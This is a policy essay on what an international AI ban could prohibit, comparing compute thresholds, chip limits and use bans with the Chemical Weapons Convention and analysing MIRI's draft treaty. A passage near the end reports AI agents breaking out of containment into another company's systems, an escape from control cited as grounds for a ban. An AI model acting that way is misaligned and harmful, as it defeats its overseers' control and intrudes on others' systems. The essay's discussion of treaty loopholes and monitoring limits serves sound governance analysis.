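# What an international ban on AI could prohibit: training runs, techniques, model weights, capabilities or uses

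## What a ban must define, and the stages at which AI could be banned

An international ban on AI would be an agreement among states to forbid some part of making, keeping or using artificial intelligence. Some proposals would ban training runs (the computations that set the numbers inside a model) above a certain size. Others would ban research techniques, the files that hold finished models, particular dangerous abilities, "superintelligence" (AI far better than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks), or uses such as weapons that pick their own targets.

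A treaty cannot simply forbid "AI", because nobody has defined the term precisely enough for a ban. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, reviewed definitions from computer scientists, legal scholars and governments and found them far too broad and too vague. If AI means a machine that achieves goals in the world, for example, a ban would cover chess programs, which don't need banning. Schuett advised dropping the term and naming the source of the danger instead: how people build a system, what they use it for, or what it can do.

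### The parts of a prohibition

Every prohibition has an object, forbidden conduct and exemptions. The object is the thing, activity or use that the text names. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, defines its object by both toxicity and purpose. The conduct is what is forbidden in relation to the object, such as developing, holding, transferring or using it. The exemptions allow certain people to do it anyway, or allow it for certain reasons.

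The effect of a ban depends as much on which activity it prohibits as on what it covers. For example, a ban on developing dangerous model weights, the numbers set during training that make up a model, stops companies from training them. A ban on transferring them lets a company train and keep them, but not publish them or send them abroad. A ban on holding them applies to everyone who already has a copy, which for a popular open model could mean many thousands of people. A ban on using them lets people keep their copies but not run them.

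A single ban can cover several objects and prohibit a different act for each. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit. It would forbid conducting training runs above a fixed ceiling, keeping large concentrations of AI chips outside monitored facilities, and doing research that leads toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. It would exempt self-driving cars and other systems built for one application, and people could keep running existing models.

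Definitions sometimes contain exemptions. The EU AI Act places duties on the makers of "general-purpose AI models", meaning models that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. This exclusion is reasonable in a law about products, but in a ban on developing dangerous models it would exempt the activity the ban was meant to prohibit.

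Schuett adds that a rule must specify whom it binds, where, and from what date. The date poses a problem for AI because a ban on new training does not cover models finished before it takes effect.

### One model, from chips to use

The candidate bans apply at different stages in a model's life. DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, illustrates these stages well. Newer models have long surpassed it, but DeepSeek published figures that many leading companies keep private, most of them in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

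DeepSeek started with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. States could impose a ban at this stage. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe a moratorium on producing new AI chips, which rival states could verify fairly easily because so few factories make the advanced ones. More often, chip controls are a way to enforce a ban on something else. The MIRI draft would allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, hardware worth about $500,000 in 2025. DeepSeek's cluster was 128 times that size, counting each H800 as one H100.

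Research took place before and during the main training run. DeepSeek's engineers had tested two of V3's main design features in an earlier model, V2, and for V3 they added a new way of spreading work evenly across the parts of the network. A ban on techniques would apply to this research, so it would have to cover people exchanging ideas and running small experiments. DeepSeek's published total of chip time excludes those experiments.

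The large training run, called pre-training, came next. The model processed 14.8 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words) in about 2.66 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on the full cluster. A compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal rule applies, would apply at this stage. Teaching the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000 chip-hours.

DeepSeek then began post-training, a much smaller round of training that turns the raw model into something useful. It fine-tuned V3 on examples and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training process rewards the better ones. This took about 5,000 chip-hours, a fifth of one percent of the total. That small share is misleading, because DeepSeek later trained the same pre-trained base further into R1, its better-known "reasoning" model, according to *DeepSeek*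 (2025), a survey of the company's models. One large run can therefore lead to several models, and a ban that covers only large runs could stop them only by stopping that first run.

A finished model's weights are a file. According to *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025), the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek's V3 take up about 1,250 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Bans on holding or transferring weights apply once this file exists. DeepSeek released V3's weights to the public soon after finishing them. Barnett and colleagues warn that preventing the use of dangerous weights becomes very difficult once they are public, so a ban on transfer can do little unless it works before release.

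The last stage is use, when somebody runs the model to get outputs (engineers call this inference) and does something with them. A ban on uses applies here and need not restrict any earlier stage. San Francisco and Boston, two cases Schuett mentions, banned facial recognition by law enforcement without forbidding anyone to develop it.

Bans on capabilities and bans on superintelligence don't correspond to any one stage of development. A ban on capabilities depends on what a model can do, which nobody can test until some version of the model exists, and post-training may then bring out abilities that the raw model didn't show. A ban on superintelligence names an outcome, so a treaty has to forbid something earlier to prevent it. The MIRI draft does this by restricting training and research. Barnett and colleagues point out that the right stage also depends on whether someone has already trained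 a dangerous system. If so, limits on training come too late, and governments have to control inference instead.

### How to count a training run

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication or an addition. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers give in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

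For large language models there is a standard estimate, which the European Commission (2025) uses in its guidelines on the AI Act:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are roughly the same thing as the weights. The six is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backward through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations.

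For DeepSeek-V3 the calculation is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take a single A100 at full speed more than 330 years. Both the parameter and token counts come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, but it is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many parts of which only a few work on any given token. The calculation uses the 37 billion parameters active for each token because the formula counts only operations that actually happen.

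The difference could decide a legal case, because the AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's formula for estimating training compute uses the *total* number of parameters, but the Commission offers it only for "dense" models, in which every parameter is used on every token. Someone who overlooked that limit and entered V3's 671 billion parameters would get about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is eighteen times too much and well over the threshold. The correct figure is about a third of the threshold.

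Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. DeepSeek's pre-training hours allow a rough check. If an H800 has the same peak as an H100, which the European Commission puts at 989 trillion operations per second, the two methods agree when the chips ran at about 35 percent of peak. The Commission assumes 50 percent in its worked examples, which would give 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP. So an outsider who knows the chips and the hours but has to guess the efficiency can miss by more than the 30 percent error the Commission allows. That matters when a model is close to a threshold, but not when the threshold is ten times away. Scher and colleagues put R1 at roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is consistent with training V3's base model a little further.

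Lawmakers must also decide which computation counts toward the total. The European Commission wants developers to count everything that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning. If a company generates 100 private training samples by computer and keeps the best 10, the computation behind all 100 counts. Failed experiments do not count, and neither does the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the computation, and that developers repeat it too often for anyone to keep measuring it. They also report estimates that post-training methods can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. If that is right, the amount of post-training computation is a poor measure of the danger it adds,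 and including it in the total would not fix that.

### Five tests for comparing the candidates

The candidate definitions differ enough that they need a common set of tests. These are whether a definition covers what can do the harm and excludes what cannot, whether it applies before the harm happens, whether others can check it, and whether it still works as the technology changes. Each section below applies only the tests relevant to its case.

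Most of this list comes from Schuett's requirements for a good legal definition. He derived them from EU and American law, where a court can settle what a vague word means. States that sign a treaty may have no such court, or may not trust the one they have, so vagueness is a bigger problem for them.

A definition that covers only systems able to achieve their goals would miss a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognize pedestrians, even though such a car most needs regulating. It is just as hard to avoid covering harmless systems. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that is useful only for weather. Because such a model could exceed a threshold based on compute alone, the Commission also considers what kind of output a model produces and how wide its abilities are. Schuett likewise recommends combining elements, and gives the example of a rule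 for facial recognition systems that are used in law enforcement and based on supervised learning (training on labeled examples). Each added element spares more harmless systems but also creates another way to evade the rule. In Schuett's example, a police force could avoid the rule by buying a system trained some other way.

A limit on computation can take effect earlier than a limit on capabilities. Developers plan large training runs in advance and know roughly how much computation they will use, so the European Commission expects an estimate before the run starts. Tests of what a model can do come later, when the model already exists and someone could steal it.

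Outside verification matters more in a treaty than in domestic law, because each side will suspect the other of cheating. Heim and Koessler note that an outside party, such as the firm that rents out the chips, can verify how much computation a customer used without learning the customer's secrets. Research can't be measured this way, so Scher and colleagues rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services for the part of their draft that covers it. They also assume that few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands.

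Technical change makes some definitions obsolete faster than others. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two years after V3 a developer could match it with about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and a threshold set just below V3's total would no longer cover an equally capable model. Schuett thought it highly uncertain whether developers would keep using today's techniques. He expected definitions of capabilities to last best. He considered it debatable how well definitions of uses would last, because some uses will hardly change but new, unforeseen ones will almost certainly appear.

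## How the Chemical Weapons Convention defines what it bans

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, entered into force in 1997 and now has 193 member states. Its inspectors supervised the destruction of the last declared chemical weapons in July 2023, according to teaching material from EUNPDC, a European network of disarmament institutes. The drafters had to ban poison gas without banning the chemical industry, which uses many of the same substances.

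Article I bars states from developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons, according to *1993 Chemical Weapons Convention*, a fact sheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross. It also bars them from making military preparations to use these weapons and from helping anyone else do any of these things. The scope of these bans depends on the definition of a chemical weapon in Article II.

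### Article II, clause by clause

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals and their precursors, munitions designed to release those chemicals, and equipment designed for use with the munitions. Each counts as a chemical weapon on its own, so a state cannot evade the ban by storing the chemicals and empty shells separately. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) publishes the treaty's text and carries out its inspections.

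The Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its "chemical action on life processes". This excludes explosives, which kill by blast and fragments, but includes tear gas, which temporarily incapacitates people. The definition doesn't cover harm to plants, so a weedkiller isn't a toxic chemical merely because it kills weeds, although the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* adds that a herbicide could count if someone deliberately poisoned people with it. A chemical's origin and method of production don't matter. The definition sets no minimum potency, so it covers many ordinary drugs and industrial products.

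The convention defines a precursor as any chemical that reacts at any stage in making a toxic chemical. On its own, this definition would cover much of what the chemical industry sells.

The clause on munitions is narrower, covering only devices "specifically designed" to harm people through the toxicity of what they release. A crop sprayer isn't covered unless someone adapts it to do so. Unlike the clause on chemicals, this one has no exception for peaceful purposes, and it hardly needs one, since a nerve gas shell has no peaceful use.

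The exception for chemicals covers four groups of purposes:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful purposes;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that don't rely on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as making smoke with white phosphorus;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The treaty forbids every purpose outside these four permitted groups instead of listing forbidden purposes, so the drafters didn't have to foresee every way of misusing a chemical. Murdering one person with a nerve agent in peacetime is therefore forbidden, even though it isn't warfare.

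Even when the purpose is permitted, the "types and quantities" of the chemical must be consistent with it. A laboratory that develops antidotes can justify a little sarin, a nerve agent, but not hundreds of tonnes. A police force could not justify any amount of sarin for crowd control, because it is the wrong type of chemical. Article II gives no figures for this test, so somebody has to judge each case. The test still helps inspectors, because a state can lie about its intentions more easily than it can hide a large stockpile.

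Under this rule, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities consistent with that purpose. The treaty therefore covers toxic chemicals as a class but uses purpose to decide what is unlawful within it. The Trench, a website on the history of chemical and biological disarmament, traces the first complete form of the idea to a draft treaty at the disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934, decades before the Convention.

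### Chlorine, thiodiglycol and an unlisted nerve agent

Waterworks use chlorine to purify drinking water, and factories use it to make plastics, paints and medicines. Suppliers sell it as a liquefied gas in steel cylinders. German forces released about 160 tonnes of chlorine near Ypres on 22 April 1915. EUISS's *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990* dates the start of modern chemical warfare to that attack.

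On 1 October 2016, a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one such cylinder near a hospital in the town of Kafr Zeita, according to an OPCW investigation (2026). The cylinder burst, injuring 35 people whom investigators could name and affecting dozens more. Laboratories found a high concentration of chloride in the rust inside it. Paint near its neck contained 21 times as much of a chemical marker for chlorine as paint on its body. The broken brass valve had turned red-brown by the next day. In tests, chlorine gas turned similar brass that color within half an hour, while bleach turned it black-green.

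These results established that the cylinder had held chlorine and leaked it from the top, but an accident at a waterworks could have left the same traces. The evidence that it was meant as a weapon came from its modifications. Someone had strapped the cylinder into a cradle with stabilizing fins and fitted a steel cap over its nose, which made it more likely to land nose-first and rupture. Devices like this became known as chlorine barrel bombs, and the German research institute GPPi considers them the Syrian government's most common chemical munition, according to Al Bawaba (2022).

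The definition applies before any harm happens, but evidence of purpose may not appear until afterward. The chlorine legally became a chemical weapon as soon as someone set it aside for the bomb. The OPCW (2022) concluded that someone had used the cylinder as a weapon more than five years after the attack, and the investigation that identified the helicopter took four more years.

Thiodiglycol is both a solvent for inks and a late-stage ingredient of mustard gas, which burns the skin, eyes and lungs. Singapore Customs (2025) lists printing ink and ballpoint pen fluid among the products that may contain chemicals of this kind. Between 1984 and 1988, a Dutch businessman, Frans van Anraat, bought more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the United States and Japan and supplied it to Iraq through companies in several countries. The Iraqi military used mustard gas against Iranians and Iraqi Kurds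 in those years.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010) recounts Van Anraat's trial. The Chemical Weapons Convention didn't exist when he made the sales, so Dutch courts convicted him of complicity in war crimes. The Court of Appeal in The Hague sentenced him to 17 years. It emphasized that he had sent twenty shipments, that Iraq came to depend entirely on him, and that he kept selling while other suppliers pulled out under international pressure. The judges thought he had acted only for money.

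His motive shows a difficulty in the Convention's wording. Article II exempts chemicals "intended" for permitted purposes but doesn't specify whose intention counts, so a trader might say that he intended only to make a profit. The ban on assisting anyone else's chemical weapons program closes most of that gap. The quantity can also help show whether the purpose is permitted, since a government that buys 1,100 tonnes of ink solvent should be able to show that it produces a matching amount of ink.

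Van Anraat also complained that "laws and customs of war", the phrase in the Dutch statute, was too vague to convict anyone. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled that some vagueness was inevitable and that the law was still clear enough for him to know how to behave. A broad prohibition can work when a court can interpret it, but a treaty may not have such a court.

The Convention can cover a new poison without listing it. On 4 March 2018, in Salisbury, England, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury that June led to a death. The agent was on none of the Convention's lists of chemicals, but it was still a chemical weapon because it was toxic and murder is not a purpose the Convention permits.

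### What the schedules do and don't do

The Convention lists chemicals in three schedules. The OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019) gives the criteria that states consider when they place a chemical on one. Schedule 1 is broadly for chemicals with little or no peaceful use that have served as weapons or closely resemble ones that have. Sarin, mustard gas and ricin are on it. Schedule 2 is for chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, that pose a significant risk but that industry doesn't make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 is for dangerous chemicals that industry may make in bulk, including phosgene and hydrogen cyanide.

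The schedules list chemicals so that states can declare their activities involving them and the OPCW can plan routine inspections from the declarations. The annex expressly provides that the schedules do not define chemical weapons. Chlorine is on no schedule but was used as a weapon at Kafr Zeita, and a state may make a small amount of sarin, which is on Schedule 1, for research into protection. Inspectors can also look beyond the listed chemicals, because a state can request a "challenge inspection" of suspected cheating, and the OPCW can investigate an alleged attack with any chemical. *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), explains that some factories making unlisted organic chemicals are also subject to verification.

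After the Salisbury poisoning, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1 in October 2018. The treaty's Executive Council recommended the change in January 2019, but one state objected, so the decision went to the full conference of member states. The conference adopted the proposal on 27 November 2019 (OPCW, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019). The same day, it adopted a revised Russian proposal to add further nerve agents, including a group called carbamates (OPCW, *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019). According to Chemistry World, these were the first additions since the Convention entered into force.

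To cover compounds that chemists might make later, the American, Canadian and Dutch proposal for new entries defines each of its two families by a general formula, with several positions where a chemist could attach carbon chains of up to ten atoms. Every combination counts as listed, including compounds nobody has made.

Even so, the lists were soon incomplete again. The additions took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack. Ten weeks later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020), laboratories tested his blood and urine and found traces of a nerve agent. It resembled two of the new entries but was not on any schedule. The treaty still banned using it as a weapon, because the treaty's definition of chemical weapons isn't limited to the chemicals on the schedules.

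Listing still has practical value. Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) notes that states must now declare A-234, the agent used on Skripal. A state that conceals a stock of it therefore breaks a reporting rule, and other states can prove that without establishing what the stock was for.

### The law-enforcement exemption

The Convention classes tear gas as a riot control agent, meaning an unscheduled chemical that rapidly causes irritation or disabling effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. Police may use it domestically, but Article I forbids armies to use the same chemical as a method of warfare. Some lawyers had disputed whether the general purpose criterion covers riot control agents. Chayes, Meselson and Smith argued in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents* that it must, because every riot control agent also meets the definition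 of a toxic chemical.

A harder dispute arose over the exemption for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". The word "including" suggests that police may use some chemicals for purposes other than riot control, but the treaty doesn't specify which ones. Governments worried that the exemption could cover chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as powerful anesthetics. In 2002 Russian forces used an aerosol of this kind to end a hostage siege in a Moscow theater, and 129 hostages died, according to a United States government statement that Lokmat Times reported. In the same statement, the United States accused unnamed countries of using the exemption to hide work on weapons.

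In December 2021 the member states decided that spraying such chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement. More than 50 states had submitted the draft, according to the Swiss ambassador's speech in its favor, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Heinz Walker-Nederkoorn* (2021). The reasoning in the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) is mostly about dose. An aerosol spreads unevenly, people react differently to the same amount, and police need it to work fast, so the margin between a dose that makes someone unconscious and one that kills can be very small. Police who fill a theater with gas can't adjust the dose for each person, as an anesthetist can. The decision doesn't affect medical use.

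The vote was 85 to 10, and Russia voted against. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, objected that the decision didn't specify which chemicals it banned, and TASS quoted him as saying that about 10,000 such substances had uses in farming, medicine and other fields. This objection is weak because the decision restricts only one way of using these substances, and the Convention has always covered chemicals it doesn't name.

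Russia's objection to the procedure is stronger. It wanted states to define the disputed terms and then amend the treaty, according to Dando's (2020) summary of a Russian paper from that year. Supporters of the 2021 decision said that it only clarified what the Convention already meant, so a vote was enough. But a majority cannot easily make the minority accept its reading, and Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* warns that the ten opponents may not feel bound. The Convention's broad definition of what it bans has worked well for new poisons, and its most serious dispute over meaning concerned an exemption that the drafters had defined loosely.

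### A purpose test without schedules

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses nearly the same test. Its Article I forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins (poisons that living things produce) unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease, justifies both the type and the amount. The Chemical Weapons Convention also uses toxicity to narrow what it covers, but a microbe doesn't have to be harmful to count as a biological agent. So only purpose, type and quantity distinguish a biological weapon from the microbes used in a vaccine laboratory or a brewery.

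The Biological Weapons Convention also has no schedules and no inspectors, two gaps that are related because routine inspections need an agreed list of what to declare. The two conventions overlap on toxins, which are both biological products and toxic chemicals. A recent case shows what the difference between the conventions means in practice. Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Jill Lawless reported for the Associated Press that two years later Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a poison found in the skin of South American frogs. Russia rejects the accusation, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*.

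The five governments said the poisoning broke both treaties, but they took the matter only to the OPCW. The Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) explains why. Under the biological treaty, they could ask Russia for voluntary consultations or complain to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The chemical treaty offers investigations and challenge inspections, and it applied to epibatidine even though the poison is not on any of its schedules. So a purpose test can define a prohibition without a list, but it does not provide a way to check compliance.

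### The separate jobs that toxicity does

An AI counterpart to toxicity would need to serve several functions at once. The most basic is limiting what the ban covers. Without the toxicity criterion, a ban on things intended to harm people would include guns, bombs and kitchen knives. EUNPDC's course includes weapons whose makers exploit poisoning and excludes those that happen to give off poisonous fumes.

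The definition is difficult to evade because toxicity is also what causes the harm. A chemist can change a molecule so that it no longer matches a schedule entry, as the makers of the poison used on Navalny in 2020 may have done. But removing the molecule's toxicity would also make it useless as a weapon.

A laboratory can test for a chemical's toxic effect on the body. The OPCW's team took blood and urine from Navalny 17 days after he was poisoned in 2020, and the samples still showed exposure to a chemical that blocks cholinesterase, an enzyme that nerves depend on. The analysts could establish this without cooperation from whoever made the poison and without finding the poison on a list.

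Finally, a definition based on toxicity covers substances that nobody has invented yet. Chemists, or AI systems that help them, may design new poisons, a risk that Hotchkiss and Clapham raise for the OPCW in *Transdisciplinary developments in science and technology present new opportunities and challenges*. The Convention will apply to any such poison from the start, without an amendment.

Toxicity alone cannot show whether a chemical is a weapon, because chlorine is just as toxic in a cylinder at a waterworks as in one dropped from a helicopter. The more peaceful uses a chemical has, the more additional evidence investigators need. The Czech Republic (2026) told the OPCW's Executive Council that there was no "plausible benign explanation" for epibatidine in a prisoner's body. If the laboratories identified the poison correctly, its presence is itself strong evidence of purpose. Chlorine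 has so many ordinary uses that its presence proves almost nothing, so investigators at Kafr Zeita had to rely on the cylinder's fins and nose cap and on evidence of the helicopter.

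## Training runs: the compute ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty

The draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 bans training runs that use more than a set amount of computation, with a few exceptions, whatever the model is for. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, limits how much of a chemical someone may hold according to its purpose.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets limits on computation. Nobody may use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model, or more than 10^23 FLOP to train one further after pre-training. Runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval beforehand and are monitored. Clusters more powerful than 16 H100s must be at declared sites that inspectors can visit.

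### What counts as training

Article II defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters. The definition lists pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play, in which a system improves by competing against itself. A developer therefore can't avoid the ceiling by calling a run something else. But the ceiling doesn't limit better prompting or letting a finished model work on a problem for longer, however much they improve the results, because neither changes the model's parameters.

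The lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, and the draft treats any training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training. Without this rule, somebody could download an open model trained with several times 10^24 FLOP, add nearly 10^24 more and claim to have stayed under the ceiling. The limit still leaves room for ordinary improvements. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, assuming its chips ran as efficiently as in pre-training, and the limit is about sixteen times that.

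A limit on FLOP also has to specify how to count operations at different levels of precision. Chips can calculate with 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and they perform more operations per second when the numbers are shorter. Scher and colleagues count every operation the chips perform or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as much as a 16-bit one, even though it is less precise.

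The definitions leave at least two gaps. The limits apply to each run, and neither Article II nor Article IV has a rule for adding runs together, so a developer might post-train one model ten times, using just under 10^23 FLOP each time. Inspectors could refuse to approve the second run, but the text doesn't require them to. The definition of a training run also doesn't mention computation that produces training data, which the European Commission counts. A developer could use a large existing model to write millions of worked examples and then train a new model on them, and perhaps only the training would count toward the ceiling.

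### Approval, exemptions and changes to the numbers

Before a run above 10^22 FLOP starts, the government concerned must give the treaty's technical body the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the total computation. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. They check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities. If France joined, a French laboratory would need American and Chinese approval for a run 300 times smaller than DeepSeek-V3's.

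The draft treaty takes purpose into account through its exemptions. The technical body may authorize safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe, even above 10^24 FLOP. A harmless weather model could be exempted this way. But the developer of a very large medical model would break the treaty unless officials had exempted it first, whereas a factory that makes plastics with chlorine needs no exemption under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Requiring prior permission makes some sense for AI because developers can't be sure, before training, what else a model will be able to do.

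The technical body can change the thresholds, but each member of an Executive Council can veto a change. At first, the only members are the United States and China. When delay would endanger security, the director-general can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

Scher and colleagues present the consensus requirement as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. The requirement also makes it harder to tighten limits that have become too loose. If better methods made 10^24 FLOP enough to train a dangerous model, the director-general could lower the ceiling for a month, but either government could then restore the old ceiling by withholding its consent.

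### Why the authors chose computation

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says it would be better to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, and afterward it may be too late to contain the model. The draft treaty instead limits the computation used in training, which developers can estimate in advance and outsiders can check. The paper adds that computation tracks both a model's cost and, roughly, its abilities.

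The amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Companies forecast the performance of large models from small experiments, using "scaling laws" that relate the computation in pre-training to how well a model predicts text. But nobody can tell from a text-prediction score whether a model could do AI research or help someone build a weapon. The laws also hold only if algorithms and data stay the same, and for now both are improving quickly. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take, and that its ceiling is a gamble that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough with the methods available when the treaty begins.

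Because of that uncertainty, the authors set the ceiling at a level that, by their count, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded by mid-2025. A run of that size cost only about a million dollars. They compare the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, when the sensible thing is to brake. They expected a treaty to take one or two years to come into effect. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what previously took three to nine times as much compute.

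The fog comparison supports a low ceiling but doesn't determine the number. If nobody knows how far away the danger is, there is as much reason to choose 10^23 as 10^24, and the authors call their figures guesses. They expect the unacceptable level to lie somewhere above the best existing models. They set the ceiling below those models because they don't know how far above, not because they want to freeze progress for its own sake. They note that people who wanted a treaty to protect jobs might choose a low ceiling for a different reason, since even small improvements in AI could put people out of work.

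### Sixteen chips and two years

A secret training run would defeat the ceiling, so the draft has to keep unmonitored clusters small. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and any model that can be trained below the threshold is harmless. Barnett co-wrote the draft, and its Article V is meant to secure the first condition.

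An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so sixteen can perform about 1.58 × 10^16. At that speed, they need about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach 10^22 FLOP. The time needed to reach the other limits scales in proportion.

| Limit in the draft | FLOP | 16 H100s at full speed | 16 H100s at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval and monitoring | 10^22 | 7.3 days | 15 days |
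| Ban on post-training | 10^23 | 73 days | 146 days |
| Ban on training | 10^24 | 2 years | 4 years |

Scher and colleagues also get 7.3 days and two years by assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' top speed, which comes to the same rate. At the 35 percent of peak that DeepSeek seems to have achieved, reaching the training ban's threshold would take nearly six years.

So the largest legal unmonitored cluster is poorly suited to breaking the training ban, but it could pass the approval threshold in a week or two and the post-training limit in a few months. Passing the post-training limit is more worrying, because post-training can start from capable models that anyone can download. Article V also caps an unmonitored cluster's memory at that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes, which offers some protection. V3's weights alone would nearly fill that memory, leaving almost no room for the extra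 numbers that training has to store, though smaller models would leave much more.

By the same figures, Article V does little to restrict use. An unmonitored cluster can run almost any open model, and Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If somebody trained a dangerous model, governments would have to watch clusters far smaller than those they would look for under this draft.

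MIRI set the limit at sixteen chips partly to avoid affecting ordinary people. A university laboratory could keep two standard eight-chip servers without telling anyone, but not three in the same building. However, small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. MIRI concedes that the sixteen-chip limit probably can't be monitored reliably.

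A cheater could link fifty hidden clusters of sixteen chips, which would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days if they worked together perfectly. Article V forbids this by treating chips that work on the same task over a network as a single cluster. It also bars owners from rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the traffic such a run produces, though he thinks a competent adversary might disguise it. Better algorithms would make the problem worse. If algorithmic efficiency improved threefold each year, then in two years a single sixteen-chip cluster could reach in 81 days the capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today.

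### Other ceilings, and a limit on nuclear tests

The 10^24 FLOP threshold is older than MIRI's draft. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, used it as a "Moratorium Threshold" above which states would ban AI systems. His lower "Danger Threshold", at 10^21 FLOP, would require developers to follow safety rules such as outside audits. States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review both thresholds, which the treaty describes as imperfect proxies.

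Miotti's treaty forbids states to allow the training, deployment, transfer, possession or use of any system above the threshold. Read literally, it would have outlawed GPT-4, which OpenAI had already trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. MIRI's draft lets people keep running old models, because many of them are public and nobody could recover every copy.

That concession depends on the old models being safe enough to leave in circulation. MIRI believed they were in 2025. The following summer, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and into another company's systems. Miotti cites this episode in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* when calling for an international ban. The break-in doesn't prove that those models could cause a catastrophe, but MIRI's exemption would cover whatever models existed when the treaty took effect, so it becomes riskier with every year of delay.

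The 2023 treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, so a developer who trained in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic could argue that hardly any of the run counted toward the threshold. MIRI's draft closes this loophole with its rule about precision.

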